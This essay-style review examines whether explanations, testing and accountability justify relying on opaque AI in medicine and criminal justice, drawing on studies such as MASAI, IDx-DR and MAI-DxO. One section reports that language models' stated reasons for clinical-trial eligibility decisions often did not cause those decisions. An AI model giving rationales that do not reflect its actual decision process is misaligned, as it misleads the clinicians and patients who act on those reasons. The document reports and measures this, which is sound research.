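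The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The heatmaps offered as explanations highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. A more faithful explanation might not have helped them, because they needed to recognise that a highlighted bone was a sign of a faulty model.

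*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, reports a similar result from another experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. Almost all of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant.

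### Developers looking for faults

Explanations have a better record with developers. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on some of the images to identify the type of X-ray machine. Although she criticizes post-hoc explanations, she thinks that even one of these would have exposed the fault. Babic and colleagues make a similar exception for researchers who use explanations to generate hypotheses.

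The exception makes sense because a developer can check an explanation before anyone acts on it. If a heatmap suggests that a network relies on the word "portable", the developer can cover the word on several hundred images and see whether the predictions change. If the explanation turns out to be wrong, the developer has lost an afternoon. A nurse with one patient and a few minutes can't run this test, so the patient may not get proper treatment if the explanation is wrong.

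Developers can also find errors that ordinary testing misses. Like the asthma error, a network's dependence on the word "portable" could go undetected in tests on new data from the same hospital, because the word goes with the same kinds of patients there.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of developers acting on what they learn. Researchers have found mislabelled examples using a technique that estimates how much each training example influenced a model. In 2025, robotics researchers used the technique to identify harmful demonstrations, and matched the best results in their field with only 33% of the original training data.

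But Orgad and colleagues regard such successes as a small part of the research. Many studies use small models and simplified tasks, and never test whether their findings lead to improvements. In one comparison of ways to steer language models, changing the prompt or retraining the model often worked better than methods based on the model's internal workings. Most of these techniques also require access to a model's internal values, which companies seldom give to customers. A hospital that buys a closed system usually has to depend on the vendor to look for faults.

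### Whether language models give their real reasons

A language model can write out reasons for its answer without any extra tool. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticisms but thinks Rudin's remedy no longer fits many uses: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." If people will use language models anyway, it matters whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its decision.

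*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a test in which language models decided whether patients were eligible for clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers changed the patient's record so that the model's stated reasons no longer applied, and asked again. For example, if a model had rejected a patient because the trial required stage IV cancer, the new record would say that the cancer had reached stage IV. If the stated reasons had caused the rejection, the model should now have accepted the patient.

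The researchers found that decisions often stayed the same, with the share that changed ranging from 26.6% to 65.0% across six combinations of model and method. Explicitly asking one system what would have to change for the patient to qualify raised its rate only from 48.9% to 57.7%. Some of these failures came from flaws in the test, since language models wrote the new records and a clinician judged only about 80% of a sample to be valid. But even if every invalid record had left the decision unchanged, the corrected rates would range from about 33% to 81%.

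When the decision doesn't change, the stated reason may still be true, because the model might have rejected the patient for two reasons and mentioned only one. Even then, a doctor who treated the stated problem and applied again would get the same refusal. Newer models may do better than the two tested, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, but a hospital would have to run this kind of test on its own system to find out, because it couldn't tell from how convincing the reasons sounded.

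The same researchers built an alternative called VERDICT. A language model translates the trial's requirements and the patient's record into logical statements, and a separate rule-based program works out whether the patient qualifies. Once the translation is made, the stated reasons must be the ones that produced the decision. On 552 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT using GPT-4.1 agreed with the reference answers 90.2% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the best system that left the decision to the language model. Most of those reference answers came from a panel of language models, but VERDICT also did best on a second set of 363 pairs that people had judged.

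This is some evidence for Rudin's claim that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, in a field where her original methods don't apply. But the translation is still opaque. When the researchers examined VERDICT's 59 disagreements with the human judgements, they traced ten to misreadings of the text and 31 to assumptions about missing information. A doctor can at least see those assumptions and correct them. Leonelli proposes a similar division for decisions about welfare benefits. Experts would specify how income, residency and other facts affect eligibility, and a language model would only extract those facts from the application. The design has not been trialled, and Leonelli calls the translation its most uncertain part.

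### When an explanation adds to tested reliability

Doctors can learn from reliability tests how often a system is right. An explanation adds to this if it helps someone identify *which* results are wrong, or find a fault that didn't show up in the test data. For that, the explanation has to reflect what the system actually did, and the reader needs an independent way to check it. For example, a developer can cover the word "portable", and an eye specialist can look at the spot that RetinaLyze has circled.

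Without such a check, an explanation may only make people more willing to agree with the AI. Researchers can miss this if they ask the wrong questions. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 118 people, who were not clinicians, rated one type of explanation higher than two others for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Those ratings don't show whether the explanation would help anyone catch more errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy, but the study included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so an explanation that persuaded doctors to accept any advice would also have produced good results.

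In the earlier formula, a useful explanation increases *c*, the share of mistakes that doctors correct, without increasing *w* so much that the gain disappears. Researchers can measure both only if they include wrong advice. They could also give some doctors false explanations without telling them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in ten cases by shuffling the reasons attached to recommended doses. If doctors do equally well with shuffled reasons, the content of the real ones isn't helping them. Ten cases are too few to settle the question, but a larger trial could use the same method.

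In the eye clinic, even a faithful explanation would help staff catch false alarms more than missed lesions. When RetinaLyze flags a healthy patient, the specialist can look at each circle and see that it surrounds a speck of dust or a reflection. When it misses a lesion, there is no circle to look at. The explanation for a negative result is that the software found nothing, and a nurse can check that only by examining the whole photograph herself, which is the work the clinic bought the software to do.

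## The view that decisions must be open to challenge and someone must answer for them

Tests, experience and explanations can all help someone decide whether to believe an AI system's output. But a prisoner denied parole because of a risk score may accept that the score is reliable and still ask what entitles the parole board to act on it. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, argue that a system's reliability alone doesn't justify acting on its output.

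### Believing an output and acting on it

Smart and colleagues, who all worked at Google, accept the reliabilist view that people can justifiably believe the output of an opaque model. They think the demand for an explanation is probably misplaced if the explanation is meant to justify belief.

Acting on that belief in a way that seriously affects someone requires moral justification as well. Smart and colleagues identify three requirements from how law, medicine and banking handle such decisions. The decision must be defeasible, meaning that new facts can overturn it. It must be contestable, so that the affected person can challenge it. And someone must be accountable for it. An opaque model can't meet these requirements by itself, because a prisoner can't argue with it or tell it about extenuating circumstances, and only people can be responsible for its failures.

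As a remedy, they propose that institutions design and test a "wrapper" of human processes around the model to meet the three requirements. They don't describe it in detail. For a parole board, it might mean showing prisoners their scores and the data behind them, holding a hearing before an official who can set the score aside, and naming the body that must answer for the choice of system.

This is closer to the reliabilist position than the paper's title suggests, since Durán and Jongsma also deny that a justified belief morally justifies a treatment. The argument is weaker on the source of its requirements, because the fact that courts and banks generally allow appeals doesn't show that they must. One good reason for appeals is that a reliable process still makes mistakes, and the person affected often knows the facts that would reveal one. Another is that officials may owe people reasons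 for what they do to them, even if giving reasons prevents no errors.

### A prisoner with a high COMPAS score

Smart and colleagues' main example is COMPAS, the commercial score that Rudin also criticised. Suppose a parole board refuses to release anyone with a high score, and 60% of prisoners with such scores are rearrested within two years (the rule and figures are invented). A prisoner could challenge the decision in several ways.

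| Challenge | Example | What the prisoner needs | Is an explanation of the model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data are wrong | Two of the four arrests on file belong to someone else | The record, and a new score from corrected data | No |
| The group statistic is a poor guide to this person | The prisoner has finished a drug treatment programme | A list of the factors in the score, and ideally their weights | Partly |
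| The rule for detention is wrong | A 60% risk is too low to justify detention | The board's rule, its reasons and the test results | No |
| The score depends on something improper | Race affects the score indirectly | The way each factor affects the score | Usually |

Mistakes in the data are probably common because COMPAS uses so many factors. The board can correct them and recalculate the score even if no one understands the formula.

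The group statistic is harder to challenge. Smart and colleagues point out that a score can support a prediction about 10,000 prisoners but can't explain why a particular one is likely to be arrested again. The same is true of a simple rule list that everyone can read, so this isn't an objection to opacity. The prisoner can still offer facts that the statistic leaves out. If a burglar has had a stroke and can no longer walk, the board can see that the usual figure doesn't apply. Drug treatment is a harder case because the score may already account for it. If it does, a board that lowered its risk estimate because of the treatment would be counting it twice.

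No explanation of the model would settle whether the rule for detention is right, because a judge who understood every step of the calculation would still have to decide how much risk justifies keeping someone in prison. Of every 1,000 prisoners the board detained under this rule, about 400 would not have been arrested again. The prisoner could argue that this is too many, or that the board is measuring the wrong thing, since Smart and colleagues note that COMPAS predicts arrests, not crimes.

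The prisoner most needs an explanation when they suspect that the score uses an improper factor. ProPublica's mistaken inference about race shows how easily an approximate explanation can mislead people in such cases. An auditor could learn something by changing one factor at a time and recalculating the score, but might miss the effect of race because it may be correlated with many factors at once.

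A hearing can also make decisions worse. If officials release the most persuasive prisoners instead of the safest ones, more people will commit crimes after release and some low-risk prisoners will stay in jail. Smart and colleagues are therefore right to ask for tests of the "wrapper" of human processes around the model as well as the model itself.

### Vredenburgh's right to an explanation

Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, gives a fuller account of why institutions owe people reasons. She thinks people have a right when a rule limiting what decision-makers may do is necessary to protect an important interest and the burden is tolerable for everyone. Here the interest is "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to influence the rules that apply to them, plan their lives around those rules, and get mistakes corrected. This matters most in institutions that people can't realistically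 avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and the job market.

One of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for and was rejected every time. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants with the same information wouldn't have known they had grounds to complain. She concludes that people need to know the rule and the reasons for it, because evidence of a possible wrong is not enough.

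Vredenburgh doesn't ask for an account of how the algorithm calculated each result, because a general description of its method can be enough. For example, an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, so they could receive a notice to repay benefits they had properly claimed while out of work. Once people knew the method, they could correct such mistakes without knowing how the system had produced their own notice. She would also provide free experts, much as welfare offices provide caseworkers, because few people have time to study every institution that affects them.

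This works well for a simple rule, but a neural network may have no simple rule to describe. Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model that imitates it, which is the kind of explanation Rudin considers untrustworthy. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems will be hard to describe accurately. When the stakes are high and an institution is distributing harms or entitlements, she would forbid an opaque procedure if people had no chance to learn how to comply with its rules. She is more lenient about benefits, such as a job with one of many employers.

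*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* makes a similar point about planning, arguing that even a reliable and fair algorithm can reduce people's autonomy by hiding how they could change its results. A prisoner who knew that finishing a course would lower their score could enrol in it. The argument is less relevant to the eye clinic, where patients can't change the result of that day's photograph.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that in most cases such a right would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a worse way of achieving what its defenders want. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think these cases are too rare to support a right. The Australian example partly supports them, since an audit could have found the averaging error before anyone received a notice. But the people with irregular incomes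 were well placed to notice the error, and without an audit the government would have had to rely on them to find it.

### Explaining the institution instead of the algorithm

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, propose explaining the choices and evidence of the people behind a system. This "institutional explanation" would tell doctors what the designers wanted the system to do, whose data they used to train and test it, how doctors took part, and when its next audit is due. For a system that detects skin cancer, it would include a warning that most of the training photographs showed light skin. Doctors defend their reliability in much the same way, by describing their training and the cases they know best.

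They give an example of what happens without such an explanation. A friend of one of the authors had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy when her doctors told her that, according to an AI system, another round would make the cancer much less likely to return. The doctors couldn't tell her how the developers had trained the system, which cancers it was best at or when anyone had last evaluated it, but they pressed her to agree. She needed to know how much confidence the prediction deserved, so that she could weigh it against more months of misery. A list of the factors that most influenced the prediction might not have helped her much.

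An institutional explanation also has to change with the evidence. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted a system that predicted which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had independently tested it. Theunissen and Browning think using it without independent tests was defensible when doctors knew very little about the disease, but no longer defensible eight months later, when the virus, the patients and medical knowledge had all changed.

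This proposal would give the COMPAS prisoner much of what they need to challenge the statistic and the detention rule, but not what they need to correct their own record. However, Theunissen and Browning wrote it for doctors, who, unlike prisoners, can choose whether to rely on a system. Prisoners also have less reason to accept an institution's account of its own good practice.

Kerasidou and colleagues argue in *Before and beyond trust* that a campaign for public trust in medical AI asks patients to accept that companies are free to honour or betray that trust. Voluntary codes of ethics don't remove this risk, and research suggests that they barely change what technology workers do. Kerasidou and colleagues therefore prefer reliance backed by binding regulation, which lets patients predict how a company will behave because it would face penalties for behaving otherwise. Trust might develop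 later if companies earned it.

*I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* describes a related proposal by a scholar named Graham. Graham would require representative data, a demonstrable social purpose, information that outsiders can check, and clear accountability, with sanctions for developers who fall short. Both proposals depend on a competent regulator that is independent of the companies. People would then have to trust the regulator instead of the company, which is an improvement if the public can remove or overrule the regulator's leaders.

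### The responsibility gap

Penalties presuppose that somebody is responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that nobody may be responsible for what a learning system does, because it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they couldn't control. With ordinary products, the instructions determine who has control. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down their house, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This division doesn't work for a learning system, because neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do.

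One of Matthias's examples closely resembles the eye clinic. A program looks for lung-cancer cells in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. When it wrongly diagnoses a healthy person with cancer, the designers can say they made the best choice available, and there was no expert on site to check the result. He thinks a good success rate doesn't help. Even if 97% of lifts run almost perfectly, we can't work out from that figure who is responsible when one fails.

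Matthias's argument is most convincing for systems that keep learning while people use them. The maker of a locked retinal screener, which doesn't learn during use, can't predict which patients it will miss but can estimate how many. By choosing to sell and buy the screener, the maker and the clinic control whether about nine patients in every 1,000 go home with undetected disease. Knowing the error rate makes them answerable for accepting it, so reliability tests are more useful here than Matthias allows.

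Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide Matthias's responsibility gap into four: blame, moral accountability, public accountability and the active duty to prevent harm. For example, a missed case at the eye clinic may be nobody's fault, but the clinic can still explain its choices to the patient and the regulator.

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener goes further and argues that there are too many responsible people, not too few. He discusses a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver must answer to them because he caused a kind of harm that all drivers have a duty to guard against. If software were driving the lorry, its engineers, testers, safety officers and users could all be answerable in this way.

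This seems right about what a missed patient is owed, but an apology from six organisations may mean little if each adds that it did its best. Bleher and Braun attribute responsibility gaps to poor handling of responsibility that is spread out in this way. They think hospitals can prevent these gaps by deciding beforehand who will answer for what.

### The moral crumple zone

When nobody has decided beforehand who must answer for a decision, people may blame whoever was nearest. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a human operator who protects an automated system's reputation by taking the blame for its failures, despite having had little control over it.

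In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, but didn't rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. The car, a modified Volvo, had automatic brakes that would probably have prevented the collision, but they were switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

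Elish's account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, shows how certification can contribute to this. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. At the most extreme angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so when a pilot did lower the nose, the warning started again. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. No certificate covered how well the pilots and autopilot worked together, so officially only the crew could have failed.

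These operators did make mistakes, which Elish doesn't deny. Her evidence is also limited to a few famous accidents, and one of them, involving the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, is a counterexample. The manufacturer was blamed, partly because months of investigation had taken place before the public heard about the overdoses. But her examples show a danger in the "wrapper", which is that an institution could meet the demand for accountability by having a person approve each output without giving that person the time, information or authority to reject it. If the eye clinic made a nurse sign every negative result, she would be answerable for nine missed patients whose disease she had no training to see.

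Patients may encourage this arrangement without meaning to. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, an interview study, found that patients' trust in AI-assisted diagnosis rested on good experiences with medical staff and on the staff's expertise and accountability. That is a sensible basis for trust only if the staff can check the system's work.

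### The charge of a double standard

Defenders of tested reliability can reply that London's published tests, designated uses and regular audits already provide for accountability. The COMPAS prisoner's lawyer could ask whether anyone had tested the score on similar prisoners, and whether the board was using it for the purpose for which it was tested. These are good questions that can be answered without explaining the model. But they help the prisoner only if someone has the power to make the board respond and to change its decision, and publishing a test doesn't give anyone that power.

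Those who defend reliability also object that critics ask more of machines than of people. London points out that doctors' stated reasons may be rationalisations, and the same is true of judges. Karlan and Kugelberg likewise think it is unjustified to demand more of automated decisions than of comparable public policies.

The objection succeeds against anyone who demands a complete account of how a model reached its output, since no judge could give one of her own decisions. It is weaker against a demand for reasons that others can check. Suppose a judge refuses to release someone and gives four previous arrests as the reason. The real cause may have been prejudice or a bad night's sleep. An appeal court can still check whether the four arrests happened and decide whether they justify detention, and a lawyer can object if the judge releases the next prisoner with the same record. The stated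 reason is useful even if it didn't cause the decision, because it commits the judge to a standard.

Institutions that use algorithms can meet this demand too, but "the score was high" isn't a reason of this kind if the prisoner can't check the score. Vredenburgh avoids the double standard by applying her right to human bureaucracies as well, and Smart and colleagues based their requirements on how institutions already treat human decisions. Algorithms should be easier to hold to account in one respect, because an auditor can look for bias by running the same model on thousands of altered records, and nobody can test a judge that way.

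### Diagnosis and punishment

The reliability camp's reply is much stronger for diagnosis than for punishment. If the retinal screener and the reoffending score were always right, patients would have little to complain about, since they came to find out whether they had the disease. But a prisoner could still object to staying in jail for a crime they hadn't yet committed, and could argue that the sentence should depend on what they had done. Better accuracy therefore can't replace the chance to argue about the rule in a criminal court.

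Medicine also has better ways to correct a wrong result. A patient who doubts a diagnosis can ask for another examination, and can refuse treatment. A prisoner can't refuse detention, and while detained can't show that they would have stayed out of trouble. The contrast is less sharp when doctors are deciding what to do about a disease rather than diagnosing it. The chemotherapy patient had to weigh a prediction against her own quality of life. The patients competing for livers in Rueda and colleagues' example can lose out to each other, so they have a claim to a fair procedure that a patient at the eye clinic doesn't have.

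But being able to challenge a result does little for the patients the eye clinic most needs to protect. A prisoner knows that the board has refused to release them and has good reason to appeal, whereas the nine patients with undetected disease believe they are fine and have no reason to ask for a second examination. These patients depend on the clinic to audit its negative results.

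## How much testing is needed to show that a system is reliable

The eye clinic has to learn its screener's miss rate from tests. A few hundred patients are enough if the clinic can tolerate about one missed case in ten. Other systems have to fail far less often, and the lower the acceptable failure rate, the more testing it takes to show that a system meets it. Passenger aircraft would need more testing than any manufacturer could carry out.

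### Trials with real patients

The trial that led to IDx-DR's authorisation shows what a study of moderate size can establish. Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no diagnosed retinopathy at ten American primary care practices. Three experts graded more detailed photographs of the same eyes without seeing the software's results. The software's maker paid for the trial, but an outside company kept the software locked, so the maker couldn't alter it or see results early.

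The researchers obtained usable results for 819 people. The software detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy and missed the other 25. It cleared 556 of the 621 people without that level of disease.

The targets were a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%, and the estimates of 87.2% and 90.7% exceeded both. But the statistical test was designed only to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, which it did. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 82% to 91%, so the true figure could still be below the 85% target. Another 40 participants had no expert grading, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Even that implausibly harsh assumption leaves sensitivity above 75%, so there is little doubt that the software detects at least three-quarters of cases in clinics like these.

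Whether this is good enough depends partly on how accurate the alternative is. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, measured against the same grading standard. However, those doctors examined different patients, and the trial had no comparison group.

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening or screening with AI. In Sweden's standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*, software gave each mammogram a risk score, used the score to send it to one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

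The trial also counted interval cancers, a measure of missed cases that matters more to patients (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). These are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are comparable to the eye clinic's nine missed patients, except that the researchers followed the women for long enough to find them.

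HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group. The trial therefore met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the result as a 12% reduction, but the rates correspond to only about 82 and 93 women. A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 for the ratio of the rates, so AI-supported screening could plausibly lead to a third fewer interval cancers or nearly a fifth more.

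The evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers is firmer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of 80,033 women that found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, summarises the larger analysis, where radiologists found 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and had 44% less reading to do with AI. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and interval cancers. It was 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%, with AI and about 74% without.

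Most of that improvement came from finding more cancers. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers might have appeared years later, and some might never have harmed anyone. The panel thinks the extra detections were mostly beneficial, because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up could show whether fewer women die. Even then, MASAI would only support using AI alongside radiologists, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

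### Simulated patients

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions and orders tests until it is ready to make a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was correct in 83% of complex cases, drawn from a set of 304 published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were correct in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they couldn't. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

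These large differences establish that MAI-DxO can choose useful questions and reason from the answers. In *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe how the simulation works. MAI-DxO starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. A language model with access to the whole case file answers MAI-DxO's questions and supplies test results. If the file has no result for a test, the model makes up a realistic one. Another model scores the final diagnosis against the correct one on a five-point scale, and four or five counts as correct.

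A real patient is harder to question than a case file. Patients forget when the pain started or leave out a medicine they are embarrassed about, whereas a doctor has already sorted the facts in the file and written them down clearly. Another weakness is that if MAI-DxO orders a scan the original doctors never ordered, its next step depends on a language model's guess about what the scan would have shown.

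The journal's cases are also unusual, because doctors publish difficult and instructive ones. Many people who visit a clinic have nothing seriously wrong with them, and a high score on hard cases can't be used to estimate how often MAI-DxO would send them for needless biopsies. The physicians worked alone, although a hospital doctor with a baffling patient would usually consult a specialist. Simulated patients can't get better or worse, so the study couldn't measure the outcomes that London considers most important.

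Simulation does let researchers test a system without hurting anyone. The researchers in the 1990s pneumonia project could have tested their neural networks on simulated asthmatic patients, but they would have learned that sending these patients home was dangerous only if the simulation included that danger. Microsoft now plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients talk to MAI-DxO and researchers compare its assessments with doctors'. The study would test how MAI-DxO performs with real patients' answers, but it could show whether patients do better only if MAI-DxO's advice affected their treatment.

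### The arithmetic of rare failures

The IDx-DR trial included 16 people with proliferative diabetic retinopathy, an advanced form of the disease in which fragile new blood vessels grow in the eye. The software detected all 16 cases. That is reassuring, but the sample is small. The software could still miss some cases in wider use, and we can calculate how high its miss rate could plausibly be.

Suppose the software misses a share *p* of such patients. If the cases are independent, the probability that it detects *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%:

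(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system handles n independent test cases without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If software detects proliferative retinopathy in all 16 patients who have it, the exact upper bound on its miss rate is 17%. Software that misses one in six such patients would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, testers need about 30,000 cases without a failure. If failures do occur, they need more.

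| Failures observed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Cases needed to rule out more than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 105,000 |

A good system can easily fail a test that allows no failures in 30,000 cases. If the required failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the system's true rate is 1 in 20,000, its chance of passing is only 22%. A developer who wanted a 95% chance of passing would need a system that failed about once in 585,000 cases.

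Testing usually takes more cases than the table suggests, because only some cases can reveal a particular failure. A screener can miss disease only in people who have it. If 12.3% of patients are ill, as in the first AEYE-DS trial, testers would have to screen about 244,000 people to include 30,000 with the disease. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites an evaluation of a retinal system called EyeArt, which covered 30,405 screening episodes in England and found a sensitivity of 95.7%. EyeArt therefore missed about one in 23 of the cases that needed a referral, a rate that can be measured without screening a quarter of a million patients.

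Independence is also hard to achieve. A test might include 30,000 patients from 300 clinics, with 100 at each. Patients at one clinic share a camera and an operator, so their results tend to be similar. Statisticians often allow for this by dividing the number of patients by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number at each clinic and *r* is the correlation between their results. Even if *r* is only 0.05, the 30,000 patients provide about as much information as 5,000 independent ones, and a test with no errors would rule out only error rates above about 1 in 1,700.

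Testers also have to recognise a failure when it happens. If the experts who grade the photographs are wrong about 1% of them, they will make about 300 mistakes in 30,000 cases. Software that fails once in 10,000 cases would produce about three failures in the same set, and testers could identify them only by re-examining every case where the software and the experts disagree.

These problems are not serious for the eye clinic, which already accepts that its screener will miss several patients in every 1,000, but they become serious when the tolerable failure rate is thousands of times lower.

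### Driving and flying

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the distance.

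Even this would not give a good estimate of the death rate. To estimate the rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human death rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test driving before selling them.

Companies have since gathered much of their mileage by carrying passengers. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about 1.4 deaths over that distance. Even a record with no deaths would therefore not have ruled out a rate of 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. Waymo added about 31 million of those miles in the last three months, and at that pace it would have passed 275 million in late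 2026.

But the 275 million figure assumes that nobody has died. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo taxi, and a person in another car was killed. If that death counts against Waymo, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. If it doesn't count because the taxi was stationary, a fair comparison would also leave out deaths in which a human driver was blameless. That would lower the human rate, so Waymo would need more miles to show that it matches it.

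Waymo's mileage is much better evidence about injuries than about deaths, because injuries are about 70 times as common. The company reported roughly 80% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and roughly 90% fewer with a serious injury or worse. Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance, although Waymo's software changed over those miles and its taxis drove mostly on city streets.

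Deaths are probably also much rarer, but inferring this from the rate of minor crashes assumes that a driverless car's minor and fatal crashes have similar causes, as a person's often do. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi from Waymo's rival Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Few human drivers would have moved the car with someone underneath it, and nobody could have predicted from a low rate of minor collisions that the software might do so.

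Aviation regulators set a far stricter target of at most one catastrophic failure of an aircraft system per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one aircraft or 342 years for a thousand. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing therefore cannot establish this level of reliability for software.

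They also rejected an obvious workaround, installing several separately written programs and letting them vote. If each of two programs failed once in 10,000 hours and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson had experimentally compared 27 programs written separately to the same specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. The programmers had tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Two neural networks trained on similar photographs would probably share mistakes too.

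Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different route. They started from near-total ignorance about a system's failure rate and calculated what an observer should believe after it has run for *t* hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *s* hours is

*t*/(*t* + *s*)

An observer who knows only the test record can't justifiably expect a system to work for much longer than it already has. After 1,000 hours without a failure, for example, there is only an even chance that the system will last another 1,000.

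### Adding evidence about the design

Yet aircraft do fly safely, and engineers had good reasons to expect this before any fleet had flown billions of hours, because they understood the materials, the backup systems and how the software was built. A safety case combines such knowledge with test results in a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Some developers of driverless cars now write them too.

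The author of a safety case divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For IDx-DR, whose design Abràmoff and colleagues describe in some detail, the argument might include these claims:

- The photographs are good enough. A separate program checks each photograph and tells the operator to try again if it is poor. The software eventually gave a result for 96% of participants whom the experts could also grade.
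- The software responds to the disease. It has separate detectors for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, for bleeding and for fatty deposits, which developers trained on more than a million small pieces of retinal images. Another program combines their findings.
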